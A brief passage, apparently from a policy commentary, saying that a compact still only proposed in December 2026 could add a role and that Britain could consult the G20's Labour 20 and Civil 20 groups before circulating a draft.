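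The compact was still only a proposal in early December 2026, so its drafters could add such a role. Earlier G20 presidencies consulted Labour 20 and Civil 20, the official groups for unions and civil society. Britain could ask both for their views before it circulates a draft.
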